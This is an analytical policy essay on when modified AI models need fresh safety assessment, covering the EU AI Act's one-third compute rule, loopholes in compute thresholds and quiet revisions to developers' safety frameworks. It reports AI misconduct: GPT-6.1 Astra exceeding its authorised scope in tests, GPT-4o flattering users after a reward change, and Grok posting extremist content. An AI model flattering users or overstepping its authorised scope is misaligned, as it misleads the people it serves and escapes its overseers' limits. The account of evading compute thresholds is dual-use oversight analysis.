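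Hiring software shows how these rules fit together. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises draft guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission would treat software that ranks job applicants as high-risk if employers rely mainly on its scores, but not software that looks for discriminatory wording in job adverts. Suppose a firm sells both:

- It retrains the ranking software every month, as it planned and assessed at the start. It needs no new assessment.
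- It replaces the language model inside the ranking software with one it had not planned for, and the new model makes different mistakes. It probably needs a new assessment.
- A customer adapts the advert checker to rank applicants. The customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it.

The definition leaves some doubt about changes that make a system worse but still acceptable. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) take "affected" to mean roughly that the system no longer complies. On that interpretation, ranking software could go from excellent to barely adequate without a new assessment, as it could under a fixed limit. But recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance.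 That wording is closer to a review trigger and would probably cover the same decline.

### Systems already on the market

No provider has yet had to apply these rules. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that EU product law already covers.

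Article 111 exempts a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date until its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that once one unit has been lawfully marketed, the exemption also covers other units of the same type and model. A firm that sells its first copy of ranking software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version. Public authorities have separate rules, and Mayer Brown thinks it is unclear whether their deadline has moved too.

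This is grandfathering, and it has the same drawback as in aviation. A firm that significantly redesigns its old software to make it fairer must make it comply with the Act, while a competitor that leaves a worse product unchanged does not have to.

### The presumption of systemic risk

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the test for high-risk systems does not fit it. The EU uses training computation instead, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act then classes it as posing *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society.

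The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and protect it against intruders. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can meet these duties. A provider may argue that its model is too weak to belong in the class, for example by citing benchmark results, but it cannot base this argument on the model's safeguards. If the Commission agrees and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

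The European Commission (2025) treats high-impact capabilities as a changing standard, because the most advanced models keep improving. It can also change the 10²⁵ threshold. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments wanted an update but the Commission had not committed to one. If the Commission raises the threshold, some existing models will fall below it even though they are no safer than before.

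### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when a company that alters someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission answered this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

If the original provider changes its own model, the result is legally the same model, however extensive the change or further training. The provider still has to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date.

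A different company, called a *downstream modifier*, becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an "indicative criterion" of such a change, the Commission uses training computation. The modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If it doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a fallback:

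| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| Training computation known or estimated | One third of that figure |
| Unknown, and the model poses systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Unknown, and the model does not pose systemic risk | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same data takes more computation in a larger model. If one model has ten times as many parameters as another, fine-tuning it on the same documents takes about ten times as much computation. Under a single absolute limit, the same fine-tuning could make the large model count as a new one but not the small one.

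A new provider's documentation has to cover only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to as well, and the new provider takes on the full duties to notify the Commission and manage the risks.

In May 2026 the Commission's website still listed only the 2025 edition of the guidelines. Mayer Brown gives two different dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, so a revision is possible but unconfirmed.

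### A fine-tune of 2 per cent

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another company fine-tunes it with 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company has used 2 per cent as much computation as the developer, and could do almost 17 times as much training before reaching the limit.

The criterion is the same whether the company taught the model to write invoices or caused emergent misalignment by training it on insecure code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. This counts against an argument one could make, that a large enough change in behaviour meets the Commission's broader test of significant change even with little computation.

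Other combinations give stranger results:

| Original training (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵, known | 5 × 10²⁴ | No, because it used 10% |
| 5 × 10²⁵, but the modifier cannot estimate it | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes, because it exceeded the fallback |
| 8 × 10²⁴, known | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No, because it used 31% |
| 5 × 10²⁵, known | Three companies in turn, 10²⁵ each | No, because each used 20% or less |

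In the top two rows, the companies do the same work, but only the one that lacks the original figure takes on a provider's duties. This gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure, although the original developer may have no reason to disclose it.

In the third row, the finished model has had 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, enough to be presumed to pose systemic risk. If the original developer had done the extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission. The downstream company does not have to, although the Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

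In the bottom row, the three companies together add 60 per cent to the original training compute. This is again the problem of small changes adding up to a large one.

### Comparing behaviour instead of computation

Pacchiardi and colleagues examined how regulators could measure the change in a model's behaviour. Their study does not represent the Commission's position, and they ran no experiments of their own.

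One method compares *capability profiles*. Evaluators score each version of the model in four broad cognitive domains, based on how difficult a task it can manage, then add up the differences between the versions. Suppose the original scores 4, 3, 5 and 4, and a fine-tuned version scores 4, 3, 5 and 6. The distance between them is 2. If another company then raises the fine-tuned version's first score to 5, the distance from the original becomes 3.

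Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference, which would still be 2 after the second change. Successive changes add up in the sum unless they reverse one another, so a regulator could use it to track the gradual drift that the one-third rule misses.

Another method compares the two versions' answers question by question. Two models can get the same score while making different mistakes, so evaluators need to know how often the answers match and how often they would match by chance. A measure called CAPA combines the two:

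κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the versions always agree with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose both versions answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right 64 per cent of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3 per cent of the time, so expected agreement is about 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, κ is about 0.71. If they agree on only 65 per cent, κ is about zero, and fine-tuning has changed the model greatly without changing its score.

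Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the law defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do, and because question-by-question results depend heavily on the choice of test. This makes sense for deciding whether a model is broadly new, but less sense for safety. If a model had learned only to help with one kind of attack, its scores in four broad domains might barely change. A capability profile also would not show that a model had become more willing to cause harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's *propensities*, or behavioural tendencies, but leave this for future work.

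Testing every modified model would be slow, so the study also considers proxies that a company could report without testing: money spent, computation, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration. None works for every change. *Quantisation*, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can change behaviour with almost no computation. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small set of added weights and cost far less than retraining the whole model. Removing a skill or piece of knowledge is also much easier than adding one, so equal amounts of training can have very unequal effects.

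A regulator could find out which proxies work by making controlled changes to several models. For example, researchers could store the same models at 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit precision and measure how much each profile changes. If precision reliably predicted the change, the regulator could set a limit on precision and skip the tests. Until someone does this for the common kinds of fine-tuning, the one-third figure rests on the Commission's expectation that that much training will significantly change a model.

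Even good measurements would not determine where to set the limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of when a modified model becomes a new one. A regulator has to decide how much change matters, and would need to know how many models would exceed each possible limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not have that data.

### Gaps in compute thresholds

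The 10²⁵ presumption has a related weakness, because developers can make a model more capable without a matching increase in training computation. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four ways of doing this and proposed a remedy for each:

| Technique | Estimated saving in training computation | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | No general figure | Count fine-tuning that exceeds 15% of the original training (proposed for the United States) |
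| Reusing a model to train another | Up to about 10 times | Lower the EU threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP, or cover any model whose teacher exceeded the threshold |
| Expanding a small trained model into a larger one | 20 to 76% | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or to 2 × 10²⁴ as a precaution |
| Using more computation for each answer | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | Convert the extra computation into its training equivalent and count it |

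They proposed the fine-tuning remedy for an American executive order, since revoked, that did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They thought fine-tuning probably already counts in the EU. They chose 15 per cent because a published formula predicts that 14.4 per cent more training reduces a model's *test loss*, its error in predicting text, by 2 per cent, and a smaller improvement could be noise.

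By the same formula, the 2 per cent fine-tune in the earlier example would reduce test loss by only about 0.3 per cent, too little to detect. It would fall below both a 15 per cent threshold and the one-third threshold, even if it had removed the model's refusals or greatly improved one skill. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that some methods have greatly improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original computation. One clear advantage of their rule over the Commission's is that it counts repeated fine-tunes together.

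*Model reuse* includes distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below. Covering every student of such a teacher would close this gap, provided regulators can find out about unreleased models. The evidence for the tenfold reduction in the threshold is weaker. Some of it shows only that students were much smaller than their teachers, not that they were equally capable. In one comparison at equal performance, the best distilled models used 60 per cent less computation, a 2.5-fold reduction.

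In *model expansion*, a developer adds untrained parts to a trained model and then trains the larger model, which learns faster than one trained from scratch. The Act's cumulative compute total probably includes both rounds of training. However, an expanded model could match the capabilities of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP while staying under that threshold, so Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models.

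The last gap concerns *inference*, the computation a model uses to answer a request. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and lets it use 1,000 times the usual amount of computation on each answer. On Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate, it may perform like a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the EU threshold. They expect the cost of each answer to discourage this. Their remedy is also hard to apply, because customers can often choose how much computation a model uses on an answer, so the same model could cross the threshold for one customer and not for another.

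### The case for a crude rule

The one-third rule is easy to plan for because a company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts, and so can tell whether it will become a provider. If the rule depended on the model's behaviour, the company would learn this only after paying for the training, and might then have to abandon the model or take on duties it had not budgeted for.

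Computation is also easy to check. A regulator can compare a company's estimate with its computing bills, whereas a dispute about behaviour would require access to both models and agreement on the tests. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson similarly said that companies should find the separate 10²³ FLOP criterion for general-purpose models fairly easy to apply.

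The rule also spares small firms. At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face website offered more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far more than a regulator could examine. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. If costs rise in proportion to computation, the company in the earlier example would spend about $1 million on its 2 per cent fine-tune and about $17 million to reach the limit, which few start-ups could do by accident.

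These are good reasons to use computation when deciding who must register with a regulator and write documentation, but weaker reasons to let a modified model rely on the original's safety tests. The Commission justified the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones and allow for them in its own assessment.

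OpenAI tried to anticipate harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss by training a dangerous version before release, but it tested only that version's skill in biology and hacking. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can reliably bound in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. If they are right, a modifier below the one-third limit may have no duty to retest the model, and the original provider has no reliable way to test for the modification's effects in advance.

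## AI developers' rules for repeating evaluations

The one-third rule leaves most decisions about retesting to the companies that train the models. The largest developers have each published a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own rules for repeating evaluations, carries out the evaluations and can change the rules.

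### Anthropic's triggers

Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic had to evaluate a model again after every fourfold rise in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. For example, doubling the computation and using a training method that is twice as efficient raises effective compute fourfold. Anthropic also had to repeat its evaluations every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

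Growth in training compute is a reasonable sign that training has changed a model, but adding a web browser to a finished model doesn't increase its training compute. The three-month deadline for repeating evaluations covers the browser, though users might have had it for most of those three months. Both triggers are hard to evade because neither requires anyone to decide whether a change is important, so people under pressure to release a product can't skip an evaluation by calling the change unimportant.

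The compute trigger applies more often when progress is faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a year in which computation grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which increases effective compute ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, and Anthropic's earlier time limit would have required two evaluations before then. Anthropic lengthened the limit to six months in 2024, but it would still be reached before the compute trigger.

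Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which came into force in February, changed the company's approach. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its models that are publicly available at the time and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. An updated model is therefore assessed regardless of what the update changed.

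In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how well its safeguards work, then explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A riskier model can pass if it is also more useful, so this standard is neither a fixed limit nor the as-approved baseline. The company says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a "strong argument" instead. The flexibility is understandable while the science is young. But although outsiders can easily check whether a report came out on time, they will find it much harder to show that its argument was too weak.

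### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI does not repeat evaluations on a fixed schedule. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A rule based on training computation would miss such improvements, so OpenAI wanted evaluations it could run more frequently. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary by AI Lab Watch, OpenAI plans to use "Scalable Evaluations" that take few resources and, less often, rigorous "Deep Dives".

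The quick tests suit a product that changes every few weeks, but they can miss a skill that experts would find with a month of effort. If OpenAI uses these tests to decide when a Deep Dive is due, a skill they miss may not get that more careful examination.

OpenAI's rules also cover a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change means the earlier reports on the model no longer reasonably apply. This trigger is sensible because it depends on whether the earlier evidence still applies, not on the size of the change. However, it works only if someone at the company rereads the earlier reports and recognises that they no longer apply.

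The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company has committed to reassessing safeguards if new evidence emerges, but evidence about what a model can do often comes from testing it again.

Google DeepMind ties its safeguards to Critical Capability Levels, and its rule for revisiting a safety case after release has become looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the company's framework. Under version 2.0, red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and revised threat models would lead the company to update the safety case. Under version 3.0, it "may" update the safety case if monitoring after release makes this seem necessary. The company can now decide each time whether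 to have a review that the older wording would have triggered.

### The margin for later improvement

A model can improve between evaluations, however often a developer repeats them. Developers usually address this by testing early and setting a warning level below the dangerous level, so that a model below the warning level cannot become dangerous before the next test. Google DeepMind has called the warning level an *alert threshold*.

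Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and its developer tests it after every fourfold rise. The developer also expects that, between tests, better fine-tuning and tools could improve the model by as much as a further 1.5-fold rise would. The model could then advance by the equivalent of a sixfold rise (4 × 1.5) before the next test, so the developer sets the alarm threshold at 100 units, a sixth of 600.

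A model at 90 units passes. By the next test it might have 360 units, and new tools might make it perform like a model with 540, which is still below 600. If the developer had set the alarm at 300, a model at 290 would have passed, and the same sixfold increase could have taken it to the equivalent of 1,740 units before anyone tested it again.

More frequent tests allow a smaller margin. If the developer tests after every doubling of compute, the factor falls to 3 and the alarm can be raised to 200. The developer can then build more capable models before it has to add safeguards, but its evaluators must run twice as many rounds of tests over the same rise in compute.

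The weak point is the figure of 1.5. Davidson and colleagues estimated that learning to use tools improved performance on some benchmarks by more than a twentyfold increase in training computation would. With a twentyfold gain, the model at 90 units would perform those tasks like a model at 1,800, without further training. A developer who allowed for this would have to set the alarm at 7.5 units, and almost every model would set it off. The same difficulty arises if an agent can build its own tools between tests, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues fear.

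A time limit between evaluations helps because it restricts how long new tools and techniques can accumulate, but it does not limit how much any one of them adds to a model's capabilities. Developers also do not know the point at which a model becomes dangerous, so evaluators have to judge from test scores how far away it is. The safety margin has to cover errors in that judgement as well as later improvements.

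### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues examined how far twelve companies had committed to such measures. They scored each company's framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent means the company did not mention the subject, 50 per cent means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 per cent means there was little room for improvement. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked the scores for consistency.

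To get full marks for evaluation frequency, a company must repeat its evaluations with the strongest available elicitation, both after a set time and after a set amount of scaling, and justify the intervals. Another criterion covers *post-training enhancements*, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding. A company scores well if it explains how it includes them in its tests, or how large a margin it leaves for later ones.

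| Developer | Commitment to repeat evaluations | Frequency score | Score for post-training enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | After a set time and after a set rise in compute | 100% | 50% |
| Naver | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | At least every six months | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Barely addressed | 10% | 25% |
| OpenAI | No regular interval | 0% | 25% |

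The median was only 5 per cent on both criteria. Amazon, xAI and Cohere scored zero on each.

Microsoft's rule addresses modification most directly, because it requires repeat evaluations specifically to measure progress in fine-tuning and tools. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to test more often but does not describe how it will account for such enhancements. It could meet every deadline by running the old test on the model without tools, while its customers used the same model with a browser and a code editor.

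Conversely, OpenAI scored 90 per cent, the highest of the twelve, for matching its elicitation to what real attackers could do, but zero for frequency. It has therefore described a thorough evaluation but has not promised when the next one will take place. OpenAI still had the second-highest overall score because the two criteria in the table together carry only about 2 per cent of the total weight.

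These scores measure what companies have promised in their frameworks. A developer that retests every week without having committed to it would score zero, and one that breaks a detailed promise would keep its high score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their scores do not measure the quality of the promised evaluations. Anthropic's score of 100 per cent is also for a policy it has since replaced.

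### When the threshold changes and the model does not

A developer can also change the threshold without changing the model. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped evaluating its models specifically for persuasion, a risk on which recent models had already reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Those models remained just as persuasive, but the framework no longer had a threshold for further increases in their persuasive skill to cross.

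In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. It released Grok 4 in July and the final framework, without those thresholds, in August. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4's results on hacking evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft. This does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, and the draft was not binding. But without those thresholds, the final framework gave evaluators no way to reach the same finding.

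Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds between February and July 2026. One was the threshold for automated research, which in version 3.0 was a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. If progress had already sped up after 2024 for other reasons, a model would have to do more to cross the new threshold than the old one.

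The change to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is harder to classify because it narrowed one part of the definition and widened another. In February a model could meet the capability requirement by significantly helping, for example, a moderately funded team with expert support. In July it had to be able to stand in for a scarce, world-leading specialist, so a model that was very useful to such a team but could not replace the specialist would no longer meet the requirement. But the July version covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the February version covered only harm far beyond that.

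Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds. Evaluators can disagree about the meaning of a phrase such as "significantly help", so a threshold is easier to test if it names a specific task that the model must perform. The NRC rewrote its criteria in 1999 because operators and staff interpreted the old ones differently. A framework written for weak models would also be of little use once models could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explains that the company used to rely on its models being too weak to cause such harm, and now needs safeguards that work for models that can.

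If a model fails an evaluation in February and a modified version passes in July, an outsider can't tell from the results alone whether the developer made the model safer, changed the definition of failure, or both. The developer could settle this by judging the July model under both the February and July definitions.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The largest revision changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

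Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the unilateral commitment. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow some of the industry-wide recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It says the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

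Other frameworks already included a similar idea. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Anthropic's version 2.2 allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had gone ahead without equivalent ones, but Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

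I think the argument gives a company some reason not to stop alone. If one company out of five paused, it might reduce the total risk very little, and it would bear the whole cost. But each company that adopts this reasoning gives its competitors a reason to do the same, and Stelling and colleagues report the concern that standards could weaken collectively as a result. The fixed limit has become a comparison with whatever is already on the market, which has the same weakness as a chain of predicate medical devices.

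The argument is also much weaker as a reason to retest less. A developer can test what its modified model can do whether or not its competitors test theirs, and it needs the results to know how much risk it is adding. Anthropic's policy is consistent with this, since it dropped the promise to pause and introduced regular Risk Reports at the same time.

### Unannounced revisions

Anthropic explained the end of its pledge at length, so anyone who followed the subject knew about it, but many smaller changes to frameworks attract no notice. In *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the published versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, split them into individual commitments, and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the person responsible, or the strength of a promise, as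 when "will" becomes "may".

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it. Eight of the revisions came with an account, and those revisions contained 392 material changes. The companies properly announced 140 of these. For another 134, they named the commitment, or the general kind of commitment, without explaining what had happened to it. They did not identify the remaining 118. Companies therefore left 30 per cent of the changes unannounced, or 64 per cent if the vague mentions also count as unannounced.

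Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the stricter standard, companies did not announce 70 per cent of the weakenings but only 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who listed the changes may have favoured additions because they were proudest of them.

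Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its policy. It did not identify 27 of them, even in general terms, when it described the revision. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, but not for this one. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research no longer gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example and refers only to acceleration beyond "historical rates". In its announcement, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened". But its next revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, so developers do not only weaken their rules.

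The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, did the first round of classification and all the reliability checks, and no second person classified the changes independently. Two of the models agreed closely with the final classification on whether a change was material, but much less on whether the company had announced it. The stricter figure also fell from 64 to 49 per cent when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments. The finding that companies announce weakenings less often is better supported, since it held in seven of the eight revisions with an account.

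If a company revises its framework without announcing the change, an auditor checking a modified model against the current version will take every weakened commitment as the standard. The auditor may never learn that the company approved the original model under a stricter one.

### Rules with legal force

GovAI describes these voluntary company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

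California's law holds developers to rules that they can change themselves. A company that no longer wants to retest every six months would risk a fine if it breached its framework, but it could comply by rewriting the framework and publishing its reasons. An American reactor operator, by contrast, needs the NRC's approval to change its technical specifications. California relies instead on public disclosure, which works better when readers can see what has changed.

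The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes a little further. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, record in a changelog how and why they changed them, and send each update to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, within five business days. Zhu argues that both regimes still allow a vague summary, and proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. By the stricter standard, companies left 60 per cent of material changes unannounced in the revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 67 per cent in later revisions. Because there were only eight revisions in total, these figures show only that the problem did not quickly disappear.

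In California, a developer that releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model must publish a report on it, as it would for a new model. The developer decides which modifications are substantial, but its framework must explain how. Under the EU code, a provider must update its report on a model if later changes seriously undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. These changes could include new tools as well as further training, so the code applies to changes that the AI Act's compute figures don't cover.

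The EU code also reduces some testing duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the provider has already assessed. This applies the as-approved baseline and spares a developer from repeating months of work for a slightly cheaper version. But the provider needs good evidence that the new model is similarly safe, because a fine-tuned model can match the original on every test of skill and still refuse far fewer harmful requests, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

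### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI applied a stricter test to one of its upgrades than any of these laws would clearly have required. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent would exceed its scope if, for example, it was asked to check one server for security flaws and went on to probe a neighbouring one.

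OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month. It tested the upgraded version and acted on the result, though it could have argued that a minor upgrade to an approved model needed little new evidence, especially if the upgrade had used a small fraction of the original computation. The problem was also in the model's behaviour, so a trigger based on compute or a threshold based on capability would probably have missed it. Without GPT-6 Astra's results on the same tests, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the upgrade behaved worse than the model already on sale or whether the company had raised its standard.

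## Two chatbot updates that went wrong: GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. The company had faced a similar decision in April 2025 about a much smaller change, an update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o. It released the update despite its testers' doubts, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users so heavily. Changes to the instructions of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to post about "white genocide" on the social network X in May 2025 and to praise Hitler there in July. Neither company had treated its change as a new model.

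### A reward for pleasing users

By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, mainly to its personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers often test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into one updated model. During training, reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and high-scoring answers become more likely.

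For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but users can also favour answers that agree with them.

A modest change in the weighting of reward signals can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a user asks whether a bad business plan is good. An honest answer scores 8 on the older reward signals and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.2 to 6.6. If they make up 30 per cent, the flattering answer does, by 6.9 to 6.8.

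OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal and adjustments to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

### What the checks measured

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before releasing the update:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
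| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests, which give different versions to different users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users preferred the update and were more likely to return each day |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it "slightly off" |

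Some of these results come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that the GPT-4o update made the chatbot too likely to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that this team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

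OpenAI released the update because users had liked it in an A/B test. But the test was a poor check on the new reward signal, because both relied on users' approval. If training taught the model to win approval by flattery, the test would record the flattery as an improvement. The expert testers used a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggested. OpenAI later called its decision to launch "the wrong call".

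The capability thresholds in force at the time covered severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not excessive agreement with users. A model can become more agreeable without getting better at hacking, so repeating all the threshold tests would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update. OpenAI also had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

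### The withdrawal and the version restored

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first account of the failure.

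The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, but OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. They do not show which version, if any, caused each crisis, but most of that spring and summer came after OpenAI withdrew the later update.

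In its longer account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and give more weight to expert testers;
- sometimes let volunteers try a version first;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### Grok's instructions

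Before Grok's failures, someone changed the text that accompanied each request. This altered the model's replies without any retraining, but it was still a modification, much like rewriting a nuclear plant's operating procedures.

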